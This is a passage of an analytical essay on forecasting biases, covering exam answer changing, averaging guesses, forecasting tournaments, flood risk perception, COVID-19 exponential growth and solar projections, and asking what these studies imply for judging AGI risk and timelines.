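The "first instinct fallacy" concerns people who don't revise at all. In a later account of their research, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report checking the psychology exams of 1,561 students at the University of Illinois for changed answers. Of 3,291 changes, 51% were from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. They also cite a review of 33 earlier studies, none of which found that changing answers had hurt students overall. Yet about three in four students believe that changing answers lowers their scores. In a survey at Texas A&M University, 55% of the faculty said that changing a first answer tends to lower scores, and 16% said that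 it tends to raise them.

The regret that helps sustain this belief also seems to distort memory. In one experiment, students took part of a college or graduate admissions test and marked which of two possible answers had been their first instinct. Sticking with that instinct led to more wrong answers than switching did, but the students remembered the opposite. Wirtz and colleagues then staged a game show in which switching and sticking did equally well. Viewers still remembered switching as the worse strategy, and more strongly so the more frustrated they had been.

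Students' reluctance to change exam answers is a different finding from anchoring. An exam question has a short list of answers, not a starting number that people can adjust too little. An anchored person may be willing to revise and still not go far enough, whereas the student is afraid to revise. Evidence for one error is therefore not evidence for the other, and giving both a single label, such as "first-guess fallacy", makes the case against AGI skeptics look better supported than it is.

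The students changed only the answers they had come to doubt, so the exam results don't show that second thoughts are better in general. Wirtz and colleagues say that first instincts are often correct. PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* describes a study in which students marked each answer as known or guessed. On the questions they were least sure of, those who kept their first answer were wrong more than half the time. Doubt was a useful signal for these students, but they had studied the subject and had probably taken many exams with an answer key, and people have had no such practice with AGI.

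### Averaging two guesses

Second guesses can also improve numerical estimates. Vul and Pashler (2008) and others found that the average of two guesses by the same person is usually slightly better than the first guess alone. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) explain in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* that this works when the second guess is in the direction of the right answer and not too far past it. If the answer is 50 and the first guess is 45, the average is an improvement as long as the second guess is between 45 and 65.

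The usual explanation is that a person's guesses vary at random around a typical value. If that value is correct, a fresh guess has about a 64% chance of improving the average, according to Gaertig and Simmons. If people instead start from their first guess and move up or down at random, the chance is about 44%.

Averaging guesses cancels random error but not a consistent tendency to guess low, so it won't improve estimates of exponential growth much. Someone who guesses 400 and then 600 for Wagenaar and Sagaria's pollution index averages 500, but the answer is about 22,000.

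Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to make second guesses more useful by telling people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too high or too low, and then estimate again. This improved the average of the two estimates. But Gaertig and Simmons found that asking whether the first guess was too high or too low can backfire. In nine experiments with 8,465 people, participants who were asked this before guessing again became more likely to make a second guess that was more extreme than the first, for example by lowering an already low percentage. This made the average less accurate for most questions, which had moderate answers, and more accurate for those with extreme answers. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes the same effect in forecasts of stock prices two weeks ahead.

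Asking people to reconsider can therefore push them further from the truth. If the result carries over to AGI, someone who gives it a 10% chance by a certain date, and is then asked whether that is too high or too low, will tend to lower the estimate. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell whether the lower estimate would be more accurate.

### How accurate forecasters revise

People revise their first guesses too little in some laboratory experiments and too much in others. Tversky and Kahneman give an example in which two thirds of the balls in an urn are one color and one third another, and someone draws 12 red balls and 8 white ones. If the urn was equally likely to be mostly red or mostly white, the odds are now 16 to 1 that it is mostly red, but people give much lower odds, moving too little on good evidence. In another experiment, participants were told that either 70%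 or 30% of a group were engineers and the rest lawyers, then read a description of a man named Dick that contained nothing relevant to his job. They put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% in both cases, so worthless evidence led them to ignore the base rate.

Forecasting tournaments are a better guide, because the questions are about real events and the answers come out within months. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analyzed a tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The main sample was 515 volunteers, who answered questions such as whether a president would lose office by a certain date and could change their forecasts at any time. On average, they revised their forecast once per question, moving the probability by 20 percentage points.

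The tournament scored each yes-or-no forecast as 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% earns 0.5. The table shows the scores that Atanasov and colleagues' model predicts for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each habit, with the other habits held at their averages. Someone average in every respect scores 0.36.

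| Habit | Low | Score | High | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts repeating the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters made frequent, small changes. The top 2%, called superforecasters, made 5.1 forecasts per question after earning that title, and moved by 11 points at a time. Their steps were smaller than the main sample's, but they took about four per question, so they moved roughly 45 points in total (counting moves in both directions), compared with 20 for the main sample. Part of the difference may be because superforecasters worked in teams, unlike the main sample.

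The two habits seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small changes had better first forecasts and so had less to correct, while those who made frequent changes began no better than anyone else but improved while the question was open. The frequent updaters also followed the news more, so the reading may have helped as much as the revising. Re-entering the same forecast, the habit closest to sticking with a first guess, had the weakest link with accuracy, which was no longer clear once Atanasov and colleagues controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

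Atanasov and colleagues also calculated how larger or smaller revisions would have changed the forecasters' scores. Making every revision 20–30% larger would have improved the scores by only 0.3%. The forecasters did revise too little on average, but this hardly affected their scores. That counts against the claim that people in general cling to their first guess. But these were educated volunteers who had signed up to make forecasts, and half the questions closed within 81 days. A question about AGI can stay open for decades, and forecasters get no scores in the meantime from which they could tell that a revision is overdue.

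### When a quick guess is good enough

A quick guess based on familiar cases is often right. Even the psychologists who made these errors famous called such mental shortcuts "highly economical and usually effective" in the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Lieder and colleagues went further in 2018 and argued that anchoring itself is a rational use of limited mental resources, because at some point the extra accuracy from more thinking isn't worth the time and effort.

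The tournament results further support the use of familiar cases. Atanasov and colleagues report that about half of the participants, chosen at random, took an hour of training in how to find comparable past cases, calculate base rates, combine sources and update on new information. The training made them roughly 8–10% more accurate. Since it covered all of these skills together, the gain can't be credited to base rates alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that judging by the past is the mistake. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which profiles the best forecasters in the same research program, adds that they treated forecasting as a skill that takes practice and constant attention to current affairs, so their good guesses were not always quick.

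A quick guess about AGI deserves more trust if the familiar cases behind it closely resemble AGI and if the person has found out how such guesses turned out. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people seldom keep a tally of their predictions, so they don't notice if the things they were 90% sure of happen only half the time. Someone who has thought for ten years that AGI is far off may have ignored good evidence, or may have had a sound estimate from the start. Telling which requires knowing what evidence the person saw and how much it should have counted.

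## Flood plains: judging a danger by one's own experience

With floods, researchers can check what evidence people had, because there are records of past floods. The classic study is *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962) by the American geographer Robert Kates. It began with the question of why flood damage in the United States had not fallen after 25 years of heavy spending on flood control.

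Kates studied LaFollette, Tennessee, a town on Big Creek that had a major flood in 1950. Using a 16-page questionnaire, he interviewed homeowners, landlords and business owners with property on the flood plain, and he compared the town with five others around the country. Most people in LaFollette accepted that floods would return. They saw the 1950 flood as one of a series, though some thought that dredging the creek had ended the danger. But they could not imagine a flood much bigger than the ones they remembered. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes a passage in which Kates called them "very much prisoners of their experience" and wrote that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about.

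Their precautions also lapsed. Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, points to the business owners who stocked up on sandbags after the flood, then gradually got rid of the sand but kept the bags. By the time they were interviewed, they weren't sure where the bags were.

Experience and expectation were less closely linked than the word "prisoners" suggests. Kates found no association between how long people had been on the site and whether they expected another flood, which is surprising if people learn from the river each year. CSULB's *Risk Perception and the Psychological Dimensions of Disaster* quotes a 1968 report, co-written by Kates, that calls the relationship with previous experience weak and most evident where damage had been very heavy. Some people also had practical reasons for not preparing. Insurance agents in LaFollette did not know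 how to get flood cover, so they never offered it.

### What 30 years beside a river can show

A 100-year flood is one with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Someone who has lived beside the river for 30 years has a 0.99^30, or 74%, chance of never having seen one. The table gives the same calculation for other floods, assuming that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent.

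| Average time between floods of this size | Chance of seeing none in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 4% |
| 30 years | 36% |
| 100 years | 74% |
| 1,000 years | 97% |

Thirty years without a terrible flood is weak evidence that a river is safe. Such a stretch is likely even if the river floods that badly once a century, and only 1.3 times as likely if it does so once in a thousand years.

Treating the worst flood of those 30 years as a limit is a bad rule too. If conditions don't change, the largest flood in any 60 years is as likely to come in the second half as in the first, so the next 30 years have a 50% chance of bringing a larger one.

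The other 26% of long-term residents have seen at least one 100-year flood. Going by their own experience, they would put the risk at 3.3% a year or more, over three times the true figure. Relying on their own experience leads most people to underestimate a rare danger and a minority to overestimate it. A flood hits a whole town at once, so its residents tend to make the same error at the same time.

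### Insurance after a flood

Purchases of flood insurance in the United States fit this pattern. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that they jump in the year after a flood and then steadily fall back to their earlier level. His summary for LSE (2014), which covers 10,841 communities and floods from 1990 to 2007, reports that the effect is gone nine years after the flood. Purchases are a reasonable measure of how risky people think floods are because a government program always offers the insurance and its prices change little after a flood (American Economic Association, 2016).

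Someone who knew the river's whole history would react much less. If a town had flooded in 5 of the last 100 years, another flood would raise the estimated risk from 5% to 5.9%, and nine dry years would then lower it to 5.5%. Gallagher found that the purchases best fit a model in which people update sensibly on the floods they know about but have forgotten older ones or never heard of them. Newcomers who don't know about past floods could produce the same decline, even if no individual forgot anything. People also learned from floods they had only heard about. In communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose a third as much as in the flooded community.

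*The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, which looks at places where insurance is voluntary, reports that insurance adoption rose 7% in the year after a flood disaster, but that the increase was gone after five years. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the increase vanished within three years inside the official 100-year flood zone, where there had been about 78 policies for every 100 houses. Just outside the zone, where there had been about 26, purchases stayed high for a decade or more. Forgetting alone would not explain this difference. Perhaps homeowners inside the zone already knew about the danger, while those outside learned something new.

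Many people still go without flood insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* cites a government estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had it.

### Learning the odds by sampling

Psychologists have reproduced the resident's situation in the laboratory. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between two gambles. Each student faced three of six such problems. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play once for real money, with each point worth two cents.

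The table shows how many students chose the option that was worth slightly more on average.

| Option worth more on average | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
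| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third problem is much like deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Most students who read the odds accepted the small certain loss, while most who sampled risked the large one. Over all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who sample give rare events too little weight.

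The samplers clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 10%. Small samples are also more likely to show a rare outcome too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, about 392 will see it fewer than the expected two times and about 323 will see it more than twice. In the experiment, 78% of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

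Students who read the odds all saw the rare outcome on the screen, and they seemed to give it too much weight. This is a standard finding in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. In the theory, each outcome has a weight inferred from people's choices, and the weights for small probabilities are larger than the probabilities themselves.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, attribute the gap almost entirely to what the samplers happened to see. They reanalyzed the original data and found that most choices fit prospect theory once they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had observed. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. These estimates were off by only about 6 percentage points on average. Sixty percent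 of the choices went against prospect theory when judged by the true probabilities, but 63% agreed with it when judged by the students' own estimates.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people neglect rare events. Experiments with repeated choices support this. People offered either a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 tend to take the certain loss at first, but they switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. They were told the odds at the start, so ignorance of the large loss can't explain the switch.

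Sampling error probably explains most of the gap in the original experiment. If so, the students who sampled judged what they saw quite well but hadn't seen enough. They could have clicked more, whereas a flood plain resident can't observe extra years of flooding at will and has to rely on other people's records. For AGI there is no such record and no agreed probability to consult.

### Availability and normalcy bias

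Slovic and colleagues explained Kates's findings by availability, the habit of judging an event likely if examples are easy to recall or imagine. This often works, since common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. In studies they describe, people estimated how many Americans die from each of 41 causes. They wrongly judged that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer, and thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. The estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, even after allowing for the true figures. Slovic and colleagues add that newspapers may also follow what the public already thinks important.

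Availability can make people worry too much as well as too little. Discussing a remote danger makes it easier to imagine, whatever the evidence. Slovic and colleagues cite scientists who publicly raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). The scarier scenarios got the most publicity, and leaders in the field soon regretted speaking up. Availability therefore does not predict that people will underestimate the danger of AGI, because many have seen an AGI disaster in a film even though nobody has lived through one.

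Normalcy bias is usually defined as refusing to plan for, or react to, a disaster that has never happened before. It can only make people too calm. It also has much weaker support as an explanation, because the definition describes a failure to act without saying what causes it. For example, a person may lack flood insurance because they expect no flood or because their agent didn't sell it. At least one list of biases that circulates among people worried about extinction supports the term with sentences almost identical to some in Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). Those sentences summarize the flood research, so the term "normalcy bias" gives that research another name without adding evidence.

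### From floods to extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote the chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He first discusses Kates's findings on floods, then cites later work on dams and levees, which make floods rarer but seem to give people a false sense of security. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. For example, if a flood costs $1 million every ten years, the damage averages $100,000 a year. If a levee makes floods ten times rarer but the town behind it grows until a flood costs $20 million, the average doubles.

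Yudkowsky concludes more generally that experience of small hazards limits how large a risk people can picture, when it should alert them to larger ones. He adds that people may tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. A footnote mentions a possible near miss, the Toba eruption about 75,000 years ago, which may have left only a few thousand survivors but happened long before writing existed.

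Yudkowsky's general rule is hard to test because it would explain inaction on major hazards whatever people had experienced. He writes that a society protected from minor hazards will ignore major ones, and that a society with regular minor hazards will prepare only for those.

The step to extinction is weaker still, because small floods are evidence about large ones. Suppose a river rises two meters about once a year and three meters about once a decade. If each extra meter makes a flood ten times rarer, a four-meter flood should come about once a century, and someone who has never seen one can still work that out. The residents Kates studied had evidence of this kind and didn't use it. Extinction has no smaller versions to extrapolate from, and humanity's survival so far doesn't supply them. People who doubt that AGI will cause extinction may be wrong, but the flood studies can't show that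 they are making the same mistake as the residents of LaFollette.

Present AI failures might correspond to the small floods, but people disagree about whether they are milder versions of an AGI disaster or a different kind of problem. Even with a proper series of comparable events, extrapolation is rough. Travis recounts that one engineering estimate of the 1,000-year flood on Big Creek was about one and a half times another source's estimate of the largest flood that could plausibly occur there. Legal Planet's *The dark art of estimating flood risks* (2017) cites a study of Houston in which more than 47% of flood insurance claims came from outside the official 100-year flood zone. Some such claims are expected, because the risk outside the zone is low but not zero. But flood maps like this are also based on the assumption that the climate and land use stay as they were.

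One can also judge an unprecedented event by similar cases. A new dam has never held back a full reservoir, but Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 fails when the reservoir first fills. The engineers of the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976, should have started from that number. There are no earlier AGIs, so the forecaster has to decide which other cases are similar enough to use.

Analysts can instead list the ways something might go wrong and estimate each one, as they did for nuclear power, but this method has its own bias. Slovic and colleagues gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, including a category for all other problems. When the researchers removed three of the main branches, the share assigned to "other" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly. An analyst who overlooks several routes to an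 AGI disaster will therefore probably allow too little for them and underestimate the total risk.

### Where experience works

Experience is a good guide to hazards that happen often. In Darlington, Wisconsin, one of Kates's comparison towns, floods were frequent, most people were sure more would come, and the town had set up a local warning system. In Desert Hot Springs, California, where floods were rare, people had done little or nothing. Both towns responded reasonably to the floods they knew. Preppers who plan for blackouts also use experience where it is reliable.

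The rarer an event is, the more experience a person needs to judge its risk. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a combined vaccine after which up to 1 in 1,000 children develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children can expect to have seen about two of the fevers, but has an 87% chance of never having seen a seizure.

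## The first months of COVID-19: the public and a doubling epidemic

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a good test of exponential growth bias in a real danger. In early 2020, people got a new case count every day, and for several weeks it grew exponentially. People who live beside a river, by contrast, may wait decades for evidence about the next big flood.

The United States had a few dozen confirmed cases at the end of February and 200,000 a month later. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) puts the average growth in March at 34.5% a day, so cases doubled every 2.3 days. In the second half of the month, the doubling time was about three days. Some of the rise came from wider testing, but people trying to predict the epidemic had no better figures.

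### What people expected

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with American volunteers in the second half of March. One group guessed the total number of US cases on each of five days, March 17 to 21. Their average guesses formed a nearly straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

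Conservatives underestimated the epidemic's growth more than liberals did. They also gave higher figures than liberals for the first three days, so they did not simply think the outbreak was small. Lammers and colleagues blame President Trump's remarks about the low early numbers, but they measured participants' ideology, not what participants had heard.

These participants were guessing about the past, so someone who remembered one figure from the news and had no idea of the others would also produce a flat line, without misjudging growth. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) asked for forecasts instead. They showed 334 people in 43 countries three weekly case counts from Germany, the United States, France or Spain, without naming the country. Participants predicted the counts for the next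 two weeks and earned a bonus for answers within 5% of the actual figures.

| Part of the outbreak | Week | Actual cases (average of four countries) | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early | 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later | 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later | 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

One large outbreak can raise an average, so the table probably overstates the error. On Banerjee and colleagues' own measure, which uses logarithms, the typical person missed 42–46% of the growth, foreseeing between five and six of every ten doublings. People's predictions curved upward but were closer to a straight line than to the real data.

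The error looks smaller when measured in time. In the later part of the outbreak, the median prediction for week 5 was about the true figure for week 4, so people were roughly a week behind. A week is a serious delay when cases triple every week. With a quantity that doubles every few months, the same proportional error would put people months behind.

Living through the growth did not seem to reduce the bias. Participants in countries with at least 1,000 cases were more biased than those in countries with fewer than 100. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in the harder-hit countries had grown tired of the subject, but they did not measure fatigue directly. The groups were small and came from different countries, so the difference may have another cause.

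### Doubling times, small steps and dates

In laboratory experiments, explaining exponential growth to people had helped little, but Lammers and colleagues had more success. In their second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume cases grow at a steady pace. Their guesses then curved upward more than the other participants' did, and they supported social distancing more. But the warning may also have frightened them, which could have raised their support even if they understood growth no better.

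The third study largely avoids this problem because everyone received the current case count and the doubling time. Half the participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead in a single step. The others estimated it in five steps of three days, each one doubling long. The group that worked in steps gave final estimates nearly three times as high and was more in favor of distancing and a lockdown. If the instructions had no effect, differences in support as large as those in the second and third studies would each occur by chance about 2% of the time. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes a repeat of the experiment with political science students, in which brief teaching again reduced the bias and raised approval of the measures.

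How growth is described also affects people's estimates of it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, questioned 459 students in Switzerland on March 25 and 26, when the country's schools and most of its shops were closed. The students read about a country with 974 cases. Some were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that they were doubling every three days. Both rates lead to about 1 million cases after 30 days. The median estimate was 15,000 among students who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. If cases rose every day by only the first day's increase, the total would be just under 9,000.

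Students were even worse at estimating how many cases slowing the disease would prevent. Cutting growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days, would prevent about 985,000 cases in the first month, but the median answers were 8,600 and 82,000.

Most of the error disappeared when Schonger and Sele asked about time. They asked other students how long the country would take to reach 1 million cases, and with either wording the median answer was the correct 30 days. Students were also nearly right about how much time slower growth would gain, with medians of 60 and 50 days against a correct answer of 50.

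This is stronger evidence than the Utrecht experiment that people judge dates better than quantities, because the Swiss students had only a small starting number and a rate to work from. People may therefore be less biased about the date of AGI than the pollution index results suggest. However, Schonger and Sele gave the students both the doubling time and the threshold, and nobody can supply either for AGI. The threshold of 1 million was also almost exactly ten doublings from the starting number, 974.

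### Whether misjudging growth changed behavior

Banerjee and colleagues found that people who underestimated growth more also reported following safety advice less. They said they stayed home less, avoided gatherings less and were more tolerant of others who broke the rules. However, they reported wearing masks more, perhaps because they went out more. These are correlations between survey answers, and Banerjee and colleagues do not claim that underestimating growth caused the behavior.

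People could also take the epidemic seriously while misjudging its growth. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* reports that 39% of a group of young Germans strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. When the whole group read three stories about people ignoring social distancing, 80%, 49% and 84% called the behavior in the respective stories unacceptable. Their disapproval could have come from listening to officials or copying friends. Poor intuition about growth is therefore not enough to explain why someone ignores a danger, and people may act without correcting it.

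### When the doubling stopped

An exponential forecast made at the end of March would have been far too high. If the 200,000 US cases on March 31 had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 205 million by April 30, and the whole population, about 330 million people, would have been infected by May 2. According to a *New York Times* essay summarized by Antena 3, only about a third of Americans had been infected by December, when mass vaccination began. That figure includes infections that no test ever confirmed, so the comparison understates the forecast's error.

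The epidemic slowed long before it ran short of people to infect. People stayed at home, and governments closed schools and businesses. US deaths rose from 39,014 on April 18 to 54,256 on April 25, a rate that would double the total in about 15 days. If deaths had still been doubling every three days, the total on April 25 would have been about 197,000.

By then, people were making the opposite mistake and predicting too many deaths. *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 18 survey that asked about 2,000 Americans to predict total deaths a week later. The average prediction was 63,429 among people who saw a graph with a linear axis and 71,250 among those who saw a logarithmic one. The first group expected a rise 60% larger than the real one, and the second expected more than twice the real rise. A few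 very high guesses could have pulled these averages up. Romano and colleagues also used a standard statistical model with straight-line forecasts, which gave 55,791, less than 3% too high.

Straight-line forecasting was badly wrong in March but nearly right in April, because the growth had changed. People had to notice that change, since always assuming linear growth or always assuming exponential growth would have failed within weeks.

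The exponential forecast was still useful because it showed what would happen if nobody changed their behavior. It turned out wrong partly because people changed their behavior in response to it. Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can offer the same excuse, so the excuse needs evidence that people did change their behavior, and there is plenty of that evidence for COVID-19.

### Linear and logarithmic graphs

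Studies of whether to plot an epidemic on a linear or logarithmic axis appear to conflict. In the journal version of *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano and colleagues asked people which of two periods had seen the larger rise in deaths. With a linear axis, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with a logarithmic axis. The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts. Hutzler and colleagues found the reverse when they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. Volunteers underestimated the number less with a logarithmic axis, and their forecasts with that axis were about right when growth averaged 31% a day.

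In both experiments, however, the logarithmic axis led people to forecast higher numbers. Higher forecasts were more accurate for Hutzler and colleagues' imaginary virus, which kept spreading fast, but less accurate for the real epidemic, which was slowing. Hutzler and colleagues had also explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers beforehand. A logarithmic axis seems to make people expect more growth, and whether that helps depends on whether the growth continues.

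The evidence that the axis changes which measures people support is weaker. Romano and colleagues report effects on support for closing businesses and wearing masks, but directly comparing their two randomly chosen groups shows no clear difference on either. The effects appear only after adjusting for people's other answers, including whether they had understood the graph, which itself depended on the axis. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (2020). Support for staying at home was the same whether people saw a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. More than half rated their support ten out of ten, so many had probably already made up their minds.

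### Thinking back to February 2020

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compares the present with the last weeks before the pandemic changed everyday life. Shumer, who runs an AI company, thinks AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His warning is mostly about jobs. He advises readers to save money and spend an hour a day experimenting with AI.

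He also says people aren't worried because many tried a weak chatbot in 2023 or early 2024, or have only used free versions, and still judge AI by that experience. This is first-guess error, whereas the COVID-19 studies are about exponential growth bias, so they aren't evidence for or against his explanation.

When something doubles every three days, half of the total has appeared in the last three days, and nine days ago there was only an eighth as much. People who wait until they see the effects around them will respond late. This part of the comparison carries over to any AI ability for as long as it grows exponentially.

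Shumer also looks at a place where the change has already happened, an approach that worked well in 2020. People in other countries could look at Italy, which had Europe's first major outbreak. Shumer's equivalent is programmers. He describes telling an AI system what to build, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished software, and he expects law, finance and medicine to change in the same way. But while the virus spread in New York much as it had in Milan, law may not resemble programming so closely. The AI system in Shumer's example checks that its app works by opening it and clicking through it, and there is no equally quick way to test a contract.

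The causes of growth are also less certain for AI. Each infected person infects others, so an epidemic grows exponentially until something reduces the number of new infections per case. The nearest equivalent is AI that helps build better AI. In the longer version of the essay, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), Shumer cites a model that contributed to its own creation. How much each generation speeds up the next is disputed.

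AI has no daily case count. The closest equivalent is METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to IEEE Spectrum, this length doubles about every seven months, while *METR Time Horizons* gives three to four months based on more recent data. Over two years, task length would grow 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 256-fold if it doubled every three. Each COVID-19 case was a harm in itself, and doctors could estimate what share of patients would die, but nobody has a similar way to convert task length into the chance of a disaster.

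AI is also improving much more slowly than the virus spread. At March's average rate, US cases grew about 500-fold in three weeks. On METR's measure, the same growth in AI would take between two and five years. That leaves more time to prepare and for the trend to reach limits.

In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón argues that the comparison fails because COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, whereas markets, regulation and slow-moving organizations hold AI back. The contrast is too sharp, since institutions did a lot to slow COVID-19. A more important difference may be that people avoided one another once they noticed the virus, which slowed its spread, whereas many who notice AI improving invest in it or start using it, which could speed it up.

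Using February 2020 as the example also means picking a case in which the alarm proved justified. In 2003, SARS spread to many countries and then ended after about 8,000 cases. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, draws the opposite lesson from COVID-19, treating the fear of extinction from AI as another panic.

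## Solar power and aircraft speed: one trend underestimated, one that ended

A forecast about an epidemic that doubles every three days can soon be checked. Technologies take years or decades to grow, so a bad forecast about one can go undetected for much longer. Forecasters made opposite mistakes about solar power and aircraft speed, which both have long records. Energy experts kept expecting solar installations to stop rising, but the installations continued to rise. In the 1960s, aviation planners expected airliners to become much faster, but today's airliners fly at about the same speed as those of 1958.

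### Projections of solar power

In its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared past projections with what the world actually built. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes Hoekstra's finding that every edition since 2002 had assumed the sector would hardly grow or would even contract. Hoekstra's chart shows actual additions as a steeply rising curve, with the projections branching off it as nearly flat lines.

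Some of these projections were out of date almost at once. In the 2015 edition's central scenario, the world would add 144 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds each year until 2040, according to RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015). The world added almost 165 GW in 2016, according to the IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017).

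The table compares three projections for solar alone with later figures. The 2016 projection comes from ScienceAlert and the 2018 one from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*. The 2026 projection and the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *Predicting Solar* by the blogger Cremieux.

| Projection made in | Solar capacity added per year | What the world added |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW, declining from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016 |
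| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| 2026 | About 600 GW until 2040 | 515–547 GW expected in 2026 |

Sources differ on the total for 2025. Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026) reports a figure of 690 GW from a research program under the IEA. By either figure, the world added at least seven times as much in 2025 as the 2018 scenario projected for 2035.

The flat line may be more accurate than the trend in 2026. China connected 111 GW in the first nine months of the year, 54% less than in the same months of 2025, when developers were hurrying to finish before a change in pricing. Cremieux therefore expects a world total of about 515 GW, and the IEA forecasts 547 GW. A flat projection of 600 GW is closer to both forecasts than the 772 GW produced by extending the past trend. But neither projection accounted for Chinese pricing, and Cremieux noticed the fall only by looking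 at monthly data on new grid connections.

### Why the projections were flat

If the world adds the same capacity every year, total capacity grows in a straight line, so the IEA was extrapolating linearly, much as critics of linear thinking would expect. But poor intuition about doubling is unlikely to be the main cause, because the IEA's analysts had computer models and plenty of time, unlike the students who guessed at number series in the laboratory.

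A more likely cause is that the central scenario has long been based on policies that governments have adopted or announced. If the model treats policy as the main reason solar grows, projected installations stop rising once those policies have had their effect. By the next edition, governments have announced more policies, and the projection starts from a higher point. The energy researcher Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, calls the result puzzling, because the agency raised its starting point every year to match the data but never seemed to adjust the trend. RenewEconomy also blames the agency for vastly underestimating how fast solar and wind costs were falling.

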